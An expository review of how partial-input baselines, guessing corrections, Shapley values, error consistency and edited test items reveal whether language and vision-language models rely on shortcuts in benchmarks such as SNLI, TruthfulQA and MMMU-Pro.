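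In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. For each prediction, they started with the last 32 tokens and added earlier text in steps until the model's top choice was the actual next token and led the second choice by at least 0.2 in probability. They left the full text in place and blocked the model from using the earlier part, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. In long documents such as government reports and book chapters, 75–80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

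That share covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. The filter is reasonable for studying what language requires, since a failed prediction does not show how much context would have been enough. But it probably removes many of the hardest tokens, such as unexpected names, so the result does not imply that 75–80% of all tokens in a document need so little context.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same prediction. Vakilian and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Most predictions again needed little context when the limit on this distance was loose. Under a strict limit, many more needed a long context, and in shorter documents a sizeable group needed nearly all of the text. A short context is often enough to identify the most likely next word but not to determine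 how likely the alternatives are.

The same distance can identify tokens that depend on text much earlier in the input. Vakilian and colleagues compared a model's predictions given only 32 tokens of context with its predictions given the full context, and flagged the tokens where the predictions differed most. When they raised the probabilities of words that the long context favoured at these points, the models answered questions about long texts better. This suggests that at least some of the differences reflect useful information. A longer context can also make a prediction worse, so a researcher should still check whether it made the actual next token more likely.

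### Whether long-context tests need a long context

Developers test long-context ability with questions about inputs that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A good score does not show that the model used a long context, because it might have answered from general knowledge or from one short passage. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for mixing long-context ability with a model's baseline ability, and proposes a test with adjustable input length and a score that separates the two.

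Cutting the input may help a model by shortening the text, but it may also remove the evidence for the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tries to separate these effects by shortening the same items from four benchmarks in two ways. In one of them, Oolong, the model must find the most or least frequent item in a text. Shortening the text can change the correct answer, so the model is scored against the answer for the text that remains.

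Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, kept the whole input available but limited how much of it the model could see at once. They used seven long-input benchmarks, including one with inputs of up to about 2 million words. They saved each input as files and let the model read parts of them with command-line tools. When the conversation reached a limit, as low as 16,000 tokens on some tests, the model wrote a summary and continued from it in a new conversation.

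Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher than it did with the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher. As the documents grew, the total length of the conversations stayed roughly the same for most tasks. Belcak and colleagues conclude that a large input does not by itself show that a task needs a long context.

This is a much weaker restriction than truncation. A model that sees only the last 16,000 tokens of a novel cannot answer a question about a detail that appears only in the first chapter, but a model that can open any page can. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do these tests without having the whole text in view at once, though the answers may still depend on distant text. Command-line tools can also search a text for a word, so some of the improvement may have come from searching.

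Summaries can also carry information past the limit. In another test, the models took one action at a time and kept only a written record of the task between actions. On SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% with this record and 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% and 84.4%, respectively. The record could preserve whatever seemed important, so these small differences do not mean that earlier steps were irrelevant. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that must recall one result from a long series of coin tosses. Any summary of limited length will eventually lose some results, which the agent could then recover only by searching the full history.

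### Leaving out the premise

A partial-input baseline removes one component of each test item instead of text beyond a certain distance. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Reduce every training and test item to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

The standard example is natural language inference, the task in SNLI. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on both sentences, and it scored 88.3%. Another, trained on only the hypothesis, scored 70.1%. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results. An earlier, simpler hypothesis-only model had reached 67%.

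A baseline's accuracy depends on which part of the input it is given. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%, correcting 15% of the remaining errors. For example, the model correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise from which it had been given only the word "camera". In the training data, children near a camera tend to be smiling. A person would not consider this one word enough to decide, and a baseline given only the hypothesis cannot detect the pattern.

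Reading tests have a similar weakness. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained models on three datasets with and without the passage each question was about. All the questions had four choices, so guessing would score 25%.

| Dataset | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| RACE++ (English exams for Chinese students) | 57.3% | 85.0% |
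| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 68.5% | 84.5% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 69.8% |

A model trained on RACE++ without passages scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, also without passages, so it must have learned something more general than the habits of the people who wrote one dataset. Liusie and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the name of Mina's sister, where a reader who has not seen the passage can still rule out "David".

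They also measured how far a model could narrow down each question, using its effective number of options:

N = 2^H, where H = − Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the answer choices. If a model gives all four choices a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4. If it rules out David and gives the other three names equal probability, N is 3. A low N shows only that the model is confident, and its answer can still be wrong. The information gained from the passage is H without the passage minus H with it. A few questions had a negative gain, which can happen when the passage contradicts what a reader would expect.

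Three graduate students then answered questions without the passages, and got 92% right on the 100 where the baseline was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain. So the questions the baseline was most certain about were mostly ones that people could also answer without reading the passages. Such a check helps to distinguish general knowledge from patterns that only a machine would detect.

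### Prompting instead of training

Researchers now often skip the training and give an existing language model only part of each item. This takes much less work, but the model can use only patterns that it already knows or can work out from what it is shown. A baseline trained on the dataset can learn patterns specific to it, such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI. A low score from a prompted model is therefore weak evidence that the dataset has no such patterns.

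A prompted model can also score well for reasons unrelated to the design of the question. If the test was in its training data, it may recognise the remaining part of an item and recall the answer. The model may instead refuse to answer, which lowers its score even if it could have made a good guess. The wording of the prompt affects how likely the model is to recall the answer or refuse.

### Picking an answer without the question

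A common test shows a model only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against guessing from the choices alone when they measured hazardous knowledge. But a model can succeed without the question for several reasons. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose four choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. The first method is a shortcut, but the second uses much of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

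A model that answers correctly from the choices alone may be using a shortcut, or it may have inferred the missing question. To tell these apart, Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the choices and took their majority answer. They also had the models guess the missing question, and a judging model checked whether the guess had the same meaning as the original. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but inferred the wrong question.

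They applied this to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items correctly from the choices alone. Removing the items for which they had also inferred the question left only 6%. Shortcuts remained in 31% of items on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with machine-written choices, and in 12% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

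The drop to 6% shows that choices-only accuracy can greatly overstate the number of shortcuts, but the 6% is uncertain. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 82% of the items in a validation sample, while labelling every item as free of shortcuts would have agreed on 64%. If the judge were wrong about 18% of the TruthfulQA items that the models answered correctly, its errors would amount to 15 percentage points, more than twice the reported 6%.

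A correct guess at the question also does not prove that the model reasoned from it. The models chose an answer before they wrote down the question, so they might have picked the odd one out and then worked out a matching question. They might also have memorised the item, which could supply both the question and the answer. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA online. They report such contamination separately, but their test for shortcuts does not exclude it.

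The shortcuts they did find had little visible effect on ordinary scores. Ten models given the complete questions averaged 73% across the benchmarks on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking.

### Answering questions about missing pictures

A simple partial-input test for models that process both images and text is to ask the question without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts still referred to an image or video as if it were there.

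The models often described the missing image in detail. When Asadi and colleagues separately asked 200 questions without images, the models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that anything was missing. One model reported the number on a car's licence plate. They call such an answer a mirage. Their mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Each of the four models had an average score between 70% and 80%, and the averages for the six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

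Accuracy without the image depended on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. In a separate test of Gemini 3 Pro, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy. Testers who ask a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

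Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model may produce such answers either directly from patterns in the text or by forming an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. An imagined picture contains no information about the real one, so either way, if the baseline scores above chance, the useful information must come from the text of the item or from what the model already knew.

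Asadi and colleagues also trained a new baseline by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the large models they tested with the X-rays, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test before fine-tuning.

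This is strong evidence that many ReXVQA questions can be answered from the text alone. It is weaker evidence about the large models, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same dataset. The large models might depend on the X-rays much more than the small one does and still score lower.

### Subtracting the guesses

The mirage score makes a baseline look stronger than it is, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose that a model answers 60% of four-choice questions correctly without the image and 80% with it. The raw ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. But guessing would score 25%, so a fairer comparison subtracts that from both, as in the news example:

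share recovered = (accuracy with part of the input − g) / (accuracy with all of it − g)

Here *g* is the guessing rate, and the result is (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55, or 0.64. To see why this makes sense, imagine a solver who knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s) · g, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers, and 80% to knowing 73%. Dividing 47 by 73 also gives 0.64.

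Without the correction, even a baseline that guesses at random gets a ratio of 25/80, or 0.31. The problem is worse with fewer choices. The VQA-RAD questions in this test have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get a mirage score of 0.71 against a model that scores 70%.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, which is enough to calculate both ratios. The guessing rate in the table is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five choices per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

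| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
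| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The models still recover a considerable share of their scores without images, but much less than the raw ratios suggest. According to the paper, every model on every benchmark scored more without images than it gained from adding them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM or on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

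The correction depends on the right guessing rate. If 60% of the answers to a yes-or-no test are "yes", a baseline can score 60% by always answering "yes", so *g* should be 60% instead of 50%. The formula also assumes that a model guesses when it does not know. A model that declines to answer can score below *g*, which makes its share too low or even negative. Refusals might partly explain Gemini 3 Pro's low scores without images, since the counts do not separate them from wrong answers.

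Guessing also complicates attempts to repair a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But three models guessing independently among five choices would get at least one right answer on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure would remove nearly half of a test even if every question required its image. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, more than guessing alone can explain, but many of the removed questions may have been sound.

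The remaining questions are also unusual. On the reduced MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The procedure keeps questions that all three models got wrong without the image, including those whose wording points to a wrong answer. A model that uses the image but is also influenced by the wording could easily do worse than chance on those misleading questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the reduced tests only to compare the models used in the filtering.

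### At least one of five models

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked five models 4,751 questions from ten datasets, once with the images and once without. At least one model was right without the image on 2,190 questions, or 46%.

This figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Five independent guessers would get at least one right answer on 97% of yes-or-no questions. Ahmed and colleagues calculated the expected figure for each format and compared it with what they observed:

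| Format | At least one model right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 86% | 97% |
| Multiple choice | 61% | 70% |
| Open-ended | 17.5% | No fixed rate |

On the first two formats, the models did worse than guessing, partly because they often declined to answer or returned nothing. GPT-5.5 gave an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. The open-ended figure is the most informative because a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly.

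The average gain in accuracy from adding the image is also more useful than the 46%. It ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points:

| Dataset | Without the image | With the image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 6% | 10% | 4 |
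| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 41% | 43% | 1 |

A model can rarely guess what a particular document says, so the large gains on DocVQA and TextVQA are unsurprising. Medical questions often describe the patient, which may be enough to suggest a diagnosis.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training may not teach a model to use images when the text is so informative. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average log loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is:

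H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the image adds little information, a model that ignores images does almost as well in training as one that uses them. The gains in the table do not estimate I, because they come from particular models and measure accuracy rather than log loss.

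The smallest gains are the least reliable. Ahmed and colleagues' models scored only 10% on MMMU-Pro with the images, while those in the *Mirage* experiment scored between 68% and 81%. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off some of the longer ones. They found a gain of 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, but the three models in the *Mirage* counts gained between 17 and 40 points. If the test setup keeps a model from making good use of the images, a small gain is not evidence that the test doesn't need them.

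## What a baseline's success or failure lets one conclude

On the hypothetical news test, a bag-of-words model scores 80% and the full model scores 90%. One researcher might conclude that the full model mostly uses telltale words, because those words alone are enough to score 80%. Another might conclude that it works out who did what to whom, because it scores 10 points higher than a model that ignores word order. Each conclusion needs a further premise that people rarely state.

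### Two arguments and their missing premises

The shortcut argument starts from a baseline's success:

1. A baseline that can use only a shortcut scores well on the test.
2. So a model can score well by using only the shortcut.
3. Therefore, the full model gets its score from the shortcut.

The conclusion follows only if a model that could use the shortcut does use it, and uses little else. There is some reason to expect a model to use the shortcut, because networks tend to learn anything that lowers their training loss. But for the same reason, they also tend to learn whatever corrects the shortcut's mistakes.

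The ability argument starts from a baseline's failure:

1. A baseline that lacks structure S scores badly.
2. The full model, which can use S, scores well.
3. Therefore, the full model has the ability that the test is meant to measure.

If the comparison was fair, the full model's advantage depends on S. This shows that the model has the ability only if nothing else could turn S into right answers, but a shortcut can also use S. In the news test, a model with word order might learn that whoever the report mentions first is usually the attacker. That rule fails on "The man that the dog bit went home", but it could still earn many points that a bag-of-words model cannot.

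### Changing the answer but keeping the shortcut

The shortcut argument assumes that models use the shortcut. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger edited items so that the right answer changed but the shortcut stayed. One SNLI hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." It was false given the original premise, in which a girl walked an ox through a green field. They made it true by rewriting the premise so that the ox carried her through the Sahara. A model that answered "false" because the hypothesis resembled other false ones would now get the item wrong.

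They edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each possible change of label. They also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. All 600 were items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, which made them likely to contain shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained on complete, unedited items then answered the edited ones:

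| Right answer before and after the edit | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| False, then true | 90% |
| False, then neither | 78% |
| Neither, then false | 78% |
| True, then false | 76% |
| True, then neither | 76% |
| Neither, then true | 42% |
| Less likely, then more likely | 76% |
| More likely, then less likely | 75% |

The word-based classifier scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the others, where guessing would score about 33% and 50%. Srikanth and Rudinger call it a bag-of-words model, but it also counted sequences of up to four words. Its scores were low partly because many of the items they chose were ones it had answered correctly before the edit. The scores do show that the edits had not introduced new words that gave away the new answers.

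The full model averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, so it was not just following the hypothesis. But it scored 91% on the ordinary test, and the drop is consistent with some reliance on shortcuts. On hypotheses that looked like "neither" and became true, it scored 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 56%. That interval includes the guessing rate, so the model may well have relied on the hypothesis for these items. The paper's title says models "can ignore context, but they don't", which is too strong a claim for this group.

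Elazar and colleagues found more mixed results when they swapped in unrelated premises, passages or images across ten datasets and four tasks. Models' reliance on partial input varied with the task and the data, so a high baseline score did not predict that reliance. These swaps can be automated, but they are a less demanding test than careful editing. A random premise usually concerns a different topic, and a model might change its answer merely because the two texts have nothing in common.

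In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a multiple-choice test from existing questions instead of writing new ones. They searched 7,611 commonsense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question closely resembled a wrong choice for the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignores the question can score no more than 50% on average, because each choice is right for one of the two questions.

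This produced 820 questions. The 12 openly downloadable models tested on them ranked in almost the same order as on the original questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means that about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and about three with ten.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater". But the rankings show only that no model relied on the choices much more than the others did, since they would also have stayed the same if all 12 had relied on the choices equally. A model's margin above 50% on the paired questions is better evidence that it uses the question. Subtracting its choices-only accuracy from its ordinary accuracy does not measure how much it uses the question, because a model may use the question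 even when it could answer correctly from the choices alone.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. Given only the answer choices, all the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The models did much better with the questions on ARC and MMLU. On Super GPQA, a graduate-level test, seeing the questions helped GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R only a little when they answered immediately, but more when they reasoned first.

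The shortcut argument's first step is that the baseline can use only a shortcut. This is also doubtful, because a strong model may infer the missing question, as in the soda can example. When a model tried to infer the question in its written reasoning on ARC, its guess matched the original question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although the reasoning in these cases passed three standard checks.

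Editing a question can also confirm that a baseline used a shortcut. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

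### Code words

Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which the ability argument fails completely. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Neither | False |
| C | False | True | Neither |
| E | Neither | False | True |

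Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither word alone helps predict the label. In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A premise-only model and a hypothesis-only model can each score no better than chance, while a model given both parts can score 100% by memorising the label for each combination, even though there are no sentences to understand.

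Real datasets contain weaker versions of this pattern. In SNLI, the premise's last noun was enough to solve 15% of the items that researchers have called "hard" because a hypothesis-only model gets them wrong, as with the word "camera" and the crying boy. Researchers have treated such failures as a sign that the items test real understanding, but neither the premise nor the hypothesis reveals this kind of association by itself.

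Items selected to defeat a baseline may still contain shortcuts that a stronger model can find. SWAG, a test about how everyday situations continue, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model with access to the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that such a dataset may be just difficult enough to fool the baselines used to build it. A baseline's failure is therefore evidence only that the dataset lacks the shortcuts that baseline could have found.

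### Two cues that do the same job, and two that need each other

Researchers often try to divide a score among several structures by removing them one at a time. This can go wrong in two opposite ways. Suppose a two-choice test has two cues, and a model trained on each combination of cues gets these scores:

| Cues available | Redundant cues | Interacting cues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
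| Only cue A | 100% | 50% |
| Only cue B | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Two cues are redundant, for example, if the words "bandage" and "clinic" both appear in a report exactly when the right answer is "yes". Removing either word alone doesn't lower the score, because the other still gives the answer. A researcher who tried only these two ablations would conclude that neither word matters, but removing both lowers it by 50 points.

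Suppose two interacting cues are code words, and the right answer is "yes" when they match and "no" when they differ. Neither word helps without the other, so removing either one lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Adding the two losses gives 100 points, twice the model's whole gain over chance. The losses add up to the total gain only if each cue raises accuracy by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

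Removing one part of a trained network may not reveal that the part contributes to a capability. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one had thrown, so a test that removes one child at a time would find no cause. In some networks, a backup component takes over when researchers switch off the main one. Mueller notes that nobody had yet found two components in a large language model that were active and redundant at the same time, like the two rocks.

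A simple calculation can tell the two patterns apart:

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

The calculation gives −50 points for the redundant cues and +50 for the interacting ones, and it would give 0 if the cues' contributions added up. It needs all four scores, but removing one cue at a time leaves out the score with neither cue.

### Averaging over the order of removal

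Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, are a popular way to divide a total among parts that interact. The method adds the parts in every possible order, records how much each one raises the score when it enters, and averages the results. With two cues, the value for A is:

φ(A) = ½ · [score with A − score with neither] + ½ · [score with both − score with B]

For the redundant cues, the formula gives cue A ½ · 50 + ½ · 0, or 25 points. Cue B also gets 25, so the shares add up to 50. For the interacting cues, the formula gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 50, which is also 25. Two cues that can replace each other therefore get the same values as two that are useless alone. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that dividing interactions evenly among the features involved mixes up these two patterns.

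*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that Shapley values can reveal little when a model does not just add up the effects of its features. In its example of such a model, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the feature's value.

A Shapley value also does not show whether a model could do without a cue. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once a model has X₃, the other two add nothing. Averaging over all six orders in which the variables can be added still gives X₁ a value of 1/3 and X₂ 5/6, out of a total of 3, because each can help when added before X₃. Removing X₁ while keeping the other two would give it an importance of zero. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that such a zero is technically correct for a feature that another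 one duplicates, and calls it debatable whether sharing the credit solves the problem.

In the news test, vocabulary seemed to account for three quarters of the full model's 40-point gain over chance. To check this, researchers could train another baseline on reports with each word replaced by its part of speech, which hides the vocabulary but keeps some information about word order. Suppose this baseline scores 50%, which is chance. If vocabulary is counted first, it contributes 30 points and word order adds 10. If word order is counted first, it contributes nothing and vocabulary adds all 40. Vocabulary's Shapley value, the average of its contributions in the two cases, is 35 points.

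The three-quarters figure would be the same whichever structure was added first only if the order-only baseline scored 60%. Even then, it would describe what models can achieve with each structure, not what this full model relies on. The number of scores required also grows quickly, because every combination of structures needs its own. Five structures require 32 scores, including the full model's.

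### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

Comparing the models' mistakes might seem a better way to find out whether the full model works like the bag-of-words model. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call their measure of this error consistency. It starts with the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, then corrects for the agreement expected if their mistakes were independent:

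expected agreement = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. In the news test, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. By the earlier count, both models were right on 770 questions and both were wrong on 70, so they agreed on 84%. That gives an error consistency of 0.10 / 0.26, or 0.38. If the models agreed on ten more questions, agreement would rise to 85% and error consistency to 0.42.

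An error consistency of 0 means that the two models' mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they fall on exactly the same questions. But models with different accuracies cannot reach 1. Accuracies of 80% and 90% allow at most 90% agreement, which limits error consistency to 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that people often overlook this limit. In the extreme case, if exactly one of the two models makes no mistakes, the value is always 0.

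Klein and colleagues also relate error consistency to a simple process in which one model sometimes copies the other and otherwise answers independently. The 0.38 in the news test would result if the full model copied the bag-of-words model on 31% of the questions, or if the bag-of-words model copied the full model on 56% of them. Since neither model really copies the other, these percentages express the strength of the overlap and do not measure reliance.

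The measure is also noisy. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the news test would run from about 0.31 to 0.46, and with 100 questions from about 0.15 to 0.62. Klein and colleagues recommend calculating such intervals by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, with replacement. They reanalysed popular comparisons of image-recognition models and found that many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

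An error consistency of 0.38 shows that the two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not why. They may be following the same misleading words, or some questions may be hard for any solver, for example because they are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. When two models both answer a four-choice question incorrectly, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 97.5% of the model pairs in one large collection of results matched more often than that. More accurate models tended to agree more, which a crude shortcut alone could hardly produce.

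Even perfect agreement would not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that use different procedures but always produce the same list. They therefore treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) mentions the idea that mistakes can serve as a proxy for internal mechanisms, but inferring a shared mechanism from shared mistakes works only if other causes of those mistakes are unlikely.

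The value is more informative next to other comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, had an error consistency of 0.71 with each other, and people averaged 0.33 with other people. ResNet-50 and people reached only 0.07, which is good evidence that they recognised the objects differently. In the news test, it would be useful to compare the full model with another baseline that also scores 80% but uses different cues. If their error consistency were also about 0.38, shared difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

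### Making the words point to the wrong answer

The bag-of-words model gets 800 questions right and 200 wrong. The full model correctly answers 770 of those 800 (96%) and 130 of those 200 (65%). If the full model always followed the same word cues, it would get all 200 wrong, so it must use something else. That could be word order, but it could also be a better set of word cues. The full model may score lower on the 200 because it relies on misleading words or because those questions are harder.

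Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing a twin of each report that uses the same words but reverses who did what to whom, so that the right answer also reverses. As with the dog and the man, a model without word order averages exactly 50% on such pairs. Suppose the full model scores 90% on the originals and 60% on the twins. It must get both versions right in at least 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. In at least 30%, it must miss the reversal and give the same answer to both.

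That result would resolve the running example much better than the original scores of 80% and 90%. The full model would be using word order on many reports and failing to use it on many others, so neither researcher's conclusion would be right. If the full model scored 90% on both versions, the shortcut argument would fail for this test. If it scored 90% and 10%, it would be giving almost the same answers as a model that can't use word order.

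Such tests often overturn plausible explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests proposed causes of a language model's behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. Other edits that had seemed worth testing changed how often the behaviour occurred by 15 percentage points or less. The paper therefore judges explanations by the results of the edits rather than by how convincing they sound.

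A crossed design applies the same idea to a whole test by combining every value of a cue with every label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. They then put each name into test reviews of both kinds:

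| Test review | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

GPT-2 would have scored 92% on a test in which the names always matched the labels, but it scored 44% when the names were reversed. A model that used only the names would have scored 100% and 0%, so GPT-2 relied on both the name and the rest of the review. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, GPT-2 followed them almost completely. Devbunova similarly used requests in benchmark layout to vary layout and purpose independently.

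### New data can share the old shortcut

Researchers often test a model on data from another source, assuming that shortcuts learned from the original data will no longer work there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One known shortcut was to choose words close to those that also appeared in the question.

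Researchers measured how much models relied on each of five shortcuts by comparing their accuracy on SQuAD test items that the shortcut could solve with their accuracy on items it couldn't. They then ranked the models by reliance and compared this ranking with the models' performance rankings on other datasets. If a dataset exposes shortcuts well, the models that rely on them least should do best on it. The Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.81 for TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. It was 0.70 for the original SQuAD test, higher than for SearchQA or NaturalQuestions.

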